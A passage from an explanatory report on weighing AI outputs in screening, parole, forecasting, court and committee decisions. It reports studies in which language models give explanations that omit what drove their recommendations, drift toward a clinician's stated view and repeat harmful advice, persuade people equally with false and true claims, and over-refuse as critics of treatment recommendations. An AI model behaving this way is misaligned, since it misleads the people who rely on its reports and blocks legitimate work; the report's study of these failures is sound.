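The adjusted figures may well be close to the truth. They hardly changed when Eisemann and colleagues also allowed for age, breast density and screening round, and a placebo test that should have shown no effect showed almost none. But the main adjustment only separates mammograms tagged normal from all the others. If radiologists also switched software because of something they saw in an untagged image, some bias remains, and it could favour either group. The study also has no results yet on interval cancers. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an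 early form confined to the milk ducts, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. MASAI is much stronger evidence because its participants were randomly assigned, even though PRAIM is more than four times as large.

### What breaks these rules

Any rule that relies on the AI's score will misdirect the cases the AI gets confidently wrong. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. More than half of these interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Many of those were probably invisible on the mammogram, so a second reader would not have found them either.

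A clinic can look for the AI's confident errors by fully reviewing a random sample of low-score cases. In the first part of the MASAI trial, a second reading of 5% of the mammograms scored 1 to 9 would have added about 1,840 readings, increasing the workload by 4%. One cancer was found per 1,000 women with these scores, so the sample would contain about two cancers. The clinic could detect a large failure fairly soon, but would need years to detect a small one.

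Changes in the population or the equipment can also shift the scores and so change how the rule divides cases. The AI in MASAI was meant to give each score to about a tenth of the mammograms, but 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women than expected had two readings. After the shift they saw in London, Kelly and colleagues called for clinics to recalibrate the cut-off and keep monitoring it. Clinics can track the share of cases at each score without waiting for diagnoses, but they won't detect a rise in the AI's mistakes this way if the shares stay the same.

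Dividing cases between AI and experts may also change how the experts judge them. Madras and colleagues, like Mozannar and Sontag, assume that an expert has the same chance of error on a given case before and after the rule takes effect. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 women on the high-score list, which was double-read, and in about one of every 1,000 on the low-score list. A radiologist who expects such different rates may read the same image differently depending on its list. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew the risk to raise fewer false alarms on the low-score list and miss fewer cancers on the high-score list. False positives did not rise overall, but the researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

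PRAIM provides weak evidence that this can happen. Among mammograms that the AI had tagged normal, the clinics found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the other group (2.3 per 10,000). The gap could mean that radiologists looked less carefully when they saw the word "normal", but the numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so it could also be due to chance or to the way radiologists chose their software. If radiologists did look less carefully, a rule based on the old rate at which they caught the AI's mistakes would send too few of these mammograms for a closer look.

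## What an AI output needs before it counts as evidence

Deferral rules and weighted averages require an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. A parole board weighing one AI output against the rest of the file needs the same estimate, but the output rarely includes it.

Suppose a parole board is considering a man whose file is marked "high risk, 87%". The number could be the probability that he will reoffend, the program's confidence in the label "high risk", the share of past cases the program got right, or his rank among other prisoners. A board member who assumes the first meaning will probably vote to keep him in prison.

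In this invented example, the manual explains that the number is a rank, so the man scored higher than 87% of prisoners. The board's staff then look up what happened to released men with similar scores and write an evidence statement.

| What the board needs to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Will police arrest him for a violent offence within two years of release? |
| Data the program used | Age, convictions and prison disciplinary record up to January |
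| Data it did not use | A psychologist's interview, a job offer, and a treatment course he finished in February |
| Record at this score | Of 1,200 released men with scores in the top fifth, police arrested 264 (22%). For all 6,000 released men, the rate was 10% |
| Errors | 936 of the 1,200 were not arrested. Of the 600 men who were, 336 had lower scores |
| Similar cases | Of 90 men over 50 with scores in the top fifth, police arrested 9 (10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%) |
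| Calibration | The program gave the 1,200 men an average probability of 30%, which was too high |
| System | Version 3.2, which also produced the record above |
| Shared sources | The parole officer's report relies on the same list of convictions |

The board now has two figures for his risk, 22% and 10%. The lower figure comes from men more like him, but there are only 90 of them, so his risk may well lie in between. If the board's action threshold is 15%, the evidence leaves the decision open, and the interview and the treatment course could settle it. The record also covers only men whom earlier boards chose to release, and no statement can fill that gap.

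The last row warns the board not to count the man's convictions twice, once through the officer's report and again through the score.

### Labels, probabilities, likelihood ratios and arguments

A label such as "high risk" is the least informative form of output, because it depends on a cut-off that someone else chose. The board can't tell whether the man is just above the cut-off or far above it, or whether the person who set it weighed false positives against false negatives as the board would.

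A probability lets the board apply its own threshold, but it depends on how common the event was where the program was calibrated. If the developer calibrated the program in a state where 10% of released men are arrested, its probabilities will be too high in a state where the rate is 2%.

A likelihood ratio keeps the evidence separate from that rate. In the example, 44% of the men who were later arrested had scores in the top fifth, compared with 17% of the others, which gives a ratio of about 2.5. The same ratio raises a starting risk of 2% to about 5%, one of 10% to 22%, and one of 40% to about 63%. A likelihood ratio is the best form for combining the score with other evidence, provided the board has a sensible starting risk and allows for any overlap. The ratio must also be the same in both populations, which someone should check.

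A written argument lets the board check each stated fact against the file, but it comes with no error rate.

### Prediction sets

When a question has many possible answers, such as which disease a patient has, an AI can give a prediction set, a list of answers that should include the right one a chosen percentage of the time. Conformal prediction can build such lists from any AI that gives probabilities.

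For a target of 90%, the hospital first sets aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose records were not used to train the AI. For each patient, it calculates a score, which is one minus the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the correct diagnosis surprised the AI. The hospital then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cut-off, $q$. For a new patient $x$, the set contains every diagnosis $y$ that satisfies

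$$1-\hat p(y\mid x)\le q$$

where $\hat p$ is the AI's probability. If $q$ is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient for whom the AI gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 25%, a clot in the lung 12% and bronchitis 8% gets a set of two, pneumonia and heart failure.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The AI's probabilities don't need to be calibrated. A poor AI's sets still have a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis, but they list many diagnoses.

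The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, the average is 90%. For a patient with the rare form, the set is more likely to miss the right diagnosis than to include it, and the doctor cannot tell this from the set. The method also takes no account of harm, which is why, in the pneumonia example, it dropped the clot, the diagnosis that could kill the patient soonest.

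The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the old ones. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes an online version that handles this by adjusting the cut-off after each case. With a target of 90%, the cut-off rises by nine small steps after a miss and falls by one after a success, so it settles where one set in ten misses the right answer. This requires someone to learn the right answer soon after each case, which rules it out for breast screening.

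Noorani and colleagues focus mainly on sets that an expert and an AI build together. The expert lists the plausible answers, then the AI removes some and adds others, using one cut-off for answers on the expert's list and another for the rest. If the doctor above proposes pneumonia and bronchitis, and the rule keeps any proposed diagnosis above 5% and adds any other above 20%, the final set is pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure.

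The two cut-offs allow two separate guarantees. One limits how often the AI removes a right answer that the expert had listed, and the other sets a minimum for how often it recovers a right answer that the expert had missed. The second is harder to provide because it depends on past cases in which the expert missed the right answer. To promise 90% recovery without adding every possible answer, the method needs at least nine such cases. If the expert misses the right answer 2% of the time, the hospital would need about 450 past cases to find nine. In tests on images, numerical predictions and medical text, the joint sets could be tuned to contain the right answer more often than the expert's or the AI's own sets, to be shorter than those sets, or both.

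A better set helps only if people decide better with it. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, the player chose which burning square of a map to deal with. The AI scored each square and blocked those that scored well below the best, and the player chose from the rest. Players with this system did about 30% better than players without it and just over 2% better than the AI alone.

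Most of the 30% comes from having a strong AI, since the AI alone was far better than unaided players. The 2% is more interesting because people with AI advice usually do worse than a strong AI alone. Players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI because the system limited how far they could depart from it. The researchers varied how much choice players had to find the amount that gave the best results. The sets of options had no coverage guarantee, and players saw the results of their choices within minutes.

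In medicine, restricting a doctor to the AI's set of diagnoses could do harm, because the doctor can't choose a diagnosis that the set leaves out. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If the sets include the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, the doctor must pick it in just over 84% of those cases to be right as often as before. Letting the doctor ignore the set avoids this harm, but it brings back the problem of judging when to trust the AI.

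### Language models

A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, one piece of text after another, and nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes what led to the answer. For example, a model could recommend against parole because of a previous officer's remark, then give a convincing explanation based on the prisoner's criminal convictions.

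The board's staff can test for this by changing the file. They take 100 old files and run each one with and without the officer's remark. If the recommendation changes in 20 files and the explanation mentions the remark in only five of them, the explanations are leaving out an influence on the recommendation. The staff should also run the unchanged files several times, since some recommendations will change from one run to the next. They can also remove a fact that is described as decisive in the explanation. If the recommendation stays the same, that fact was probably not decisive.

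Explanations that fail these tests can still be useful. A reader can check each factual claim against the file, and may discover that the model misunderstood the question, as Lorenz and Fritz did when they read their simulated experts' reasoning about ransom payments. The board should treat the explanation as a list of claims to check, and should not give the recommendation more weight because the explanation is well written.

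A model's stated confidence needs a separate test, because a model can be accurate and still badly calibrated. The staff collect cases that were settled after the model's training ended, ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct in each case, and group the answers by probability. If the model gave a probability of 90% in 100 cases and was right in 72, they should treat its next 90% as about 72%.

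In recent studies, models' calibration varies with the form of the question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports good calibration on selected forecasting questions, but Lorenz and Fritz (2026) and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the ranges models gave for numerical estimates were far too narrow. Good calibration on yes-or-no forecasts is therefore weak evidence about the same model's estimate of a cost or a death toll.

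Some users run the model repeatedly and treat the share of identical answers as its confidence. This measures how consistent the answers are, but the model can give the same wrong answer every time. A test of any confidence measure applies only to that measure, with the model version and instructions used in the test.

### A hurricane model with a public record

The US National Hurricane Center keeps the kind of record that the parole board's staff had to put together. Every six hours during a storm, it forecasts the storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, it checks these forecasts, and those of the computer models its forecasters use, against what happened. It compares their accuracy only on cases that all of them forecast, so a model doesn't score better because it has no forecasts for the difficult storms.

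Google DeepMind's model became part of this process in 2025. It learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere the way conventional models do. The table gives average errors from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Each cell lists the official forecast's error first and the DeepMind model's second.

| Average error in 2025 | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
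|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, position (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic, wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

The report also measures skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and how past storms behaved. For Atlantic positions three days ahead, the baseline was off by 293.5 nautical miles, so the model's skill was 77% and the official forecast's was 72%.

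No single error rate describes the model, because it was clearly better than the forecasters at predicting where storms would be in three days but worse at predicting wind speeds in the Pacific. The contrast was even greater for the European Centre's AI model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes that model as excellent at predicting position in 2025 but as having no skill at predicting wind speed.

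The samples are also smaller than they look. The three-day Atlantic figures rest on 103 forecasts, but these came from only about 11 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same error. Forecasters could also consult the model, so the official forecast was not independent of it. Even so, the table contradicts Wallace Hogsett's claim in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, because that was no longer true of storm positions at several lead times.

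Preliminary results for 2026 favour the model more strongly. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The model's five-day position errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. It was about as accurate as the forecasters on wind speed, and the best results came from HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects for their past errors.

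Average error also leaves out consistency, which matters to officials who can't easily reverse an evacuation order. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path jumped back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the forecasters had settled on the right path sooner.

In October, the forecasters relied heavily on the DeepMind model for Hurricane Isaias. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that, three days before landfall, the leading physics models pointed to Louisiana or Mississippi, while the DeepMind model pointed to Florida, where the storm came ashore. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said the official forecast was still 20% to 40% more accurate on the storm's strength, and that the model had done poorly on the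 path of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, so the season will add little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes.

The evidence statement's items on system version and shared sources also apply here. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* identifies the newest version as WeatherNext 3, and an earlier version's record supports a new one only as far as the two behave alike. An NHC official told AFP, in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, that in 2026 the centre added the DeepMind model to some of the programs that combine several models. Agreement between one of these programs and the DeepMind model is therefore not fully independent confirmation, because the program's output depends partly on that model. The same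 official said that physics models had built the baseline on which the AI models were trained.

Nobody can fully explain the AI model's hurricane forecasts. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". They still use the model because they know how often it has been wrong and by how much.

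### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the test for expert testimony in American courts. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If an expert used an AI to reach a conclusion, the test covers that use. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output alone, or through a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works.

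Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. According to a summary in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule covers "machine-generated evidence" that is offered without an expert and would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. The court would have to find that the evidence meets Rule 702's four requirements, unless it is the output of basic scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee responsible for the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

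Many objections concerned the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes any computer printout. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied, in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this." Her reply is strong because a party that can already avoid the reliability test by leaving out the expert gains nothing from a rule that imposes the test.

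The committee revised the draft in May 2026, and *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by its chair (Furman, 2026), sets out the new text. The revision replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It keeps the four requirements and adds that a party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though the court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice. The rule does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof.

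The accompanying note lists what a judge should consider, and much of the list matches the evidence statement. It includes whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether its output can be reproduced or audited. It also includes whether independent bodies have evaluated the system and whether the opponent has enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence unless the party offering it shows through an expert that the system has a low error rate. A hurricane model with a record of scored forecasts could pass this test more easily than a language model's one-off analysis of a case file.

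The list does not mention whether the output shares sources with other evidence in the case. The rule governs only whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Since nobody can cross-examine a program, the note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. The rule would also not cover many uses of risk scores, because the federal evidence rules do not apply at sentencing.

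The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to publish the revised draft yet. It planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether the rule is needed. Critics who want to wait argue that there is no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association reply that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

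## AI findings in committee deliberation

Juries, parole boards and hospital committees decide as groups, and members usually hear one another's views before the decision is final. A group can outperform its best member because its members know different things, but it can also do worse than that member if people don't share what they know or change their answers to fit in.

### How a group differs from a single expert

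In a discussion, information that everyone has tends to crowd out information that only one person has. Suppose each of three committee members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a chance of $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%, of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know separately. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave such a task to 138 groups of three people, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Everyone saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member had two more per candidate that nobody else saw. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed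 to a different person. Of the 46 groups that worked without AI, 15 agreed on the right candidate. On average, these groups mentioned only 1.7 of the six private ratings for that candidate.

An AI finding that goes to the whole committee is shared information, so members will probably discuss it more than something only one of them has noticed. That helps if the AI has found something new. If the AI worked from the file everyone has read, the discussion takes time away from what individual members could add.

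Early statements also anchor later ones. If the chair of a parole board begins by putting a prisoner's risk at 10%, a member who privately thought 40% may say 25%, and the next speaker hears two estimates, the second already influenced by the first. An AI finding shown at the start can anchor every member at once. Five members who have all moved towards the AI's number may then appear to have reached it independently.

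Rank can keep people from speaking at all. A junior doctor may not mention a doubt after the head of department has given an opinion. An AI finding that supports the doubt could make it easier to raise, because the junior doctor can point to the finding instead of relying on her own authority. But if the AI agrees with the head of department, the junior doctor has to contradict both. None of the studies described below measured which effect is stronger.

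### Six roles for an AI

The effect of an AI on a discussion depends partly on the role it has.

| Role | What the AI does | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit | Provides a fixed output, such as a score or a map, for members to interpret | The output looks more certain than it is |
| Witness | Answers members' questions | The answers shift towards the questioner's view, or persuade people whether or not they are right |
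| Independent first opinion | Judges the case without seeing anyone else's view | It raises many false alarms, and the group may dismiss the correct ones too |
| Voting member | Has a vote that counts towards the decision | The group counts the same evidence more than once |
| Assigned critic | Raises objections to the option the group favours | It objects to good and bad options alike |
| Summariser | Condenses the case file or the discussion | It leaves out a fact that nobody then looks for |

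### The exhibit: how planners present a forecast

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell of two regional planning bodies in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-based program that simulates how land use, traffic and the local economy may change over 20 years. UrbanSim makes speculative scenarios look as polished as more reliable ones. The researchers conducted 110 interviews and spent more than 72 hours observing the work.

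Ocean's planners showed the public detailed 3D graphics, emphasised how much data they were based on and said "this will happen". Their audiences came to treat the simulation as the future itself and saw little need for planners to interpret it. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts with less detail and kept discussions about what residents wanted separate from the modelling. Their audiences continued to see the forecasts as uncertain and to rely on the planners' judgement.

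The two organisations may have differed in other ways, and the study examined how people saw the forecasts and the planners, not whether either region made better plans. Mountain's approach also leaves people less able to challenge the model, since they see less of it. A committee can partly avoid this problem by seeing the full output together with the model's error record.

### The witness: questions and persuasion

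Committee members can question a language model, for example by asking which test result would change its recommendation, but the way they ask may affect the answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 published medical cases with 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then did so again after receiving a clinician's reasoning and instructions to do its own analysis.

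When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than before, partly because they could copy it. When the clinician's list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. This effect varied widely between models, from a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro. The conversations were simulated, but the results suggest that a committee should get the model's answer before anyone tells the model what they think. If a doctor first tells the model that she suspects pneumonia and it gives the same diagnosis, the committee may be hearing her opinion twice.

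Arguments from an AI system can also influence committee members whether or not those arguments are right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released in June 2026, compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy issues, the AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

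The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate.

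These participants were discussing political opinions with a stranger, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Specialists on a committee know more about their cases and can check claims with one another. However, the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. An AI arguing live in a meeting could therefore plausibly have more influence than its evidence deserves, though this is untested.

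A committee could reduce this risk by accepting only one short written statement from the AI and having a member check its claims before the discussion. A length limit alone would not be enough, because the AI persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters even when limited to human length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a committee often votes within minutes of hearing the arguments.

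### The independent first opinion: the German third-reader study

An AI can contribute a finding to a committee without taking part in its discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at six sites of a German screening unit, with 15,356 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A mammogram went to a consensus meeting of the two radiologists and a programme director if either radiologist found it suspicious or the AI gave it the highest risk score. The doctors could see the AI's result at the meeting, where they decided whether to recall the woman.

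| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women referred to the consensus meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The AI added 861 cases to the meetings, and the doctors dismissed 83% of them, compared with 51% of the cases that a radiologist had referred. The ten extra cancers found came with 139 extra recalls of women without cancer, or about 14 per cancer. If we ignore the extra meeting time, using the AI as a third reader is worthwhile when missing one of these cancers is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

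Finding these ten cancers may matter less than finding others, because one was in situ and the other nine were invasive but of a type that usually grows slowly. Some might never have caused harm. If the clinic had relied on the AI alone, it would have missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. An average radiologist reading alone would have missed about two of those 12, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

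The study can't show how well doctors in the meetings judged the AI's findings. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the score may have biased the doctors, and the study had no comparison group of meetings without it. They also did not follow the women long enough to learn whether any of the 712 dismissed AI referrals were cancers. In the British arbitration study, some of the AI findings that people overruled were cancers.

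In this arrangement, the AI could put a case on the agenda but had no vote on the outcome. This may make differences in rank less of an obstacle, because nobody at the meeting has to insist on discussing the case.

### Tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists who recommend treatment for cancer patients. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested two language models on 17 real cases at the university hospital in Mainz. The board discussed each patient as usual and reached a decision before seeing the models' recommendations. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model's recommendation showed that the board had overlooked or misjudged something.

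The board changed one of the 17 decisions (6%, interval 0% to 29%). In that case, one of the models had flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. Board members judged that the advice contained potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. For example, the models sometimes missed earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents. Both were small models running on an ordinary laptop, without access to the text of the treatment guidelines, so the trial provides little evidence of what the strongest systems could do.

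Many other studies only measure how often an AI agrees with a board. Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, compared ChatGPT's recommendations with a Turkish board's decisions on 100 patients and reported 76.4% concordance. That number is actually Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

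$p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, which was about 0.32 in this study. A kappa of 0.764 means that they agreed on about 84 of the 100 patients. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) repeats the 76.4% in a table of published systems as if it were the share of matching decisions.

An AI model's rate of agreement with a committee can be misleading even when it is reported correctly. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, several models generally agreed with a board for liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers in about 60% to 70% of cases. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of its 107 patients, so a program that recommended chemotherapy for everyone would have agreed with it 72% of the time. The paper also notes that a board's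 decision is not necessarily the only right answer.

Agreement also depends on the cases and the model. In *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models*, two models matched a head and neck board on 84% and 92% of 25 simulated cases. The Mainz study used real cases, but also different models and a different measure. Its models ranked the board's full first-line treatment first for only six and seven of the 17 patients. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* found substantial agreement with one model but less with a more cautious one.

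The Mainz trial measured how often the AI led the board to change its mind. This is more useful than measuring how often they agreed, because an AI that always agreed with the board would add nothing to its decisions. A larger trial would also need to measure whether the changes helped patients.

### The voting member, and why several runs are one vote

The hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree, gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI. A larger committee could also give an AI a vote. If four doctors and an AI are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of the five will be right 94.2% of the time.

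Suppose the hospital runs the model three times, gets the same answer each time and counts it as three votes. The AI's answer then wins by four votes to three if just one doctor agrees with it, and the committee's accuracy falls to 88.1%. Seven voters with independent errors would reach 96.7%. The extra votes do harm because all three runs use the same model and case file, so they repeat the same mistakes.

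Some answers change from one run to the next, so repeated runs are useful for removing errors that a model doesn't make consistently. Lopez and colleagues gave models a clinician's reasoning that included harmful recommendations, and ran each model 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the recommendations that could lead to a patient's death. Keeping only what a model recommended in more than half of its runs reduced this to 5.3%. For recommendations that could cause moderate harm, the figure fell from 54.6% to 23.0%.

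*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* used a majority vote of three runs on each of 30 cases. The majority answer still deviated from German guidelines in nine cases, and five of those deviations were major. A committee can therefore use repeated runs to get a steadier opinion from a model, but should count them as one opinion. Using different models helps less than adding the same number of independent opinions would, because the models' errors are correlated too.

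### Critics and summarisers

In the other 92 groups in the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues used GPT-5 to guide the discussion. After new messages, the model rated how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate as a devil's advocate. If the highest rating was above 70 out of 100, the model wrote that message. It could not see the candidates' ratings and did not know who the best candidate was.

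In half of the groups with AI, the AI wrote to everyone at once, and in the other half it wrote to each member privately. In each half, 26 of the 46 groups (56.5%) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of the groups without AI. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with AI (interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the improvement is statistically significant but its size is uncertain. Participants preferred the AI that wrote to everyone, and some of those who received private messages disliked that members saw different things.

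The AI may have improved agreement more than information sharing. Groups without AI mentioned 1.7 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private AI messages and 2.3 for groups with the shared AI. Only the increase with the shared AI was significant. A group counted as right only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with AI. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last member to join a correct majority. If the majority is wrong, the same influence could remove a useful dissent.

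The experiment also can't show which of the three kinds of message helped. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model got groups to share more information. However, Córdova and colleagues report that the model did not reliably make the groups' decisions more accurate.

A critic needs to distinguish good proposals from bad ones. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight configurations of language models as checkers of treatment recommendations based on tumour genetics. Some recommendations had evidence behind them but still needed an oncologist's review, for example because information was missing. The correct label for these was "partially supported", but each configuration got at least 83.3% of these cases wrong. The paper calls this over-refusal.

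A committee will soon learn to ignore an AI critic that objects to almost everything, and with good reason. If the AI objects to 95% of bad recommendations and 90% of good ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The committee can still use the critic to check that it has considered an alternative, but should not treat an objection as evidence against its decision.

Current models seem better at summarising cases than at recommending treatment. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) had cancer specialists rate several models' output on cases from multiple hospitals. Case summaries received average scores between 3.57 and 4.59 out of 5, and recommendations between 2.0 and 3.6. Preparing a case by hand can take from five minutes to more than an hour, so good summaries could save a lot of time.

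A highly rated summary may still omit something the board needs. The specialists often gave high ratings to summaries that differed substantially from their own. This may mean that there are several good ways to summarise a case, but a reader can also overlook what a fluent summary leaves out. If all members rely on the same summary, they will all miss any fact it omits, so at least one member should read the original file.

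### A procedure for using an AI finding

Two established methods for combining expert judgements can keep members' views independent for as long as possible. The Delphi method, which Lorenz and Fritz used with simulated experts, keeps estimates anonymous, and its panellists usually do not meet. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates so that members can share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. They do not have to agree at the end.

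The following procedure adds an AI finding to these methods. The example is a five-member parole board that will refuse parole if it estimates the prisoner's risk of reoffending to be above 15%.

1. Each member reads the file and privately records an estimate with reasons. The five estimates are 8%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 40%. A secretary obtains the AI's finding without telling the AI what anyone thinks. The German screening study tested this step with AI, because both radiologists and the AI read each mammogram separately. The Mainz board also judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, but did so as a group.

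2. The secretary shows everyone the five estimates without names, together with the AI's finding and its error record. In the screening study, doctors saw the AI's result at this stage, though without an anonymous list of estimates. In Mainz, they saw it only after making a decision.

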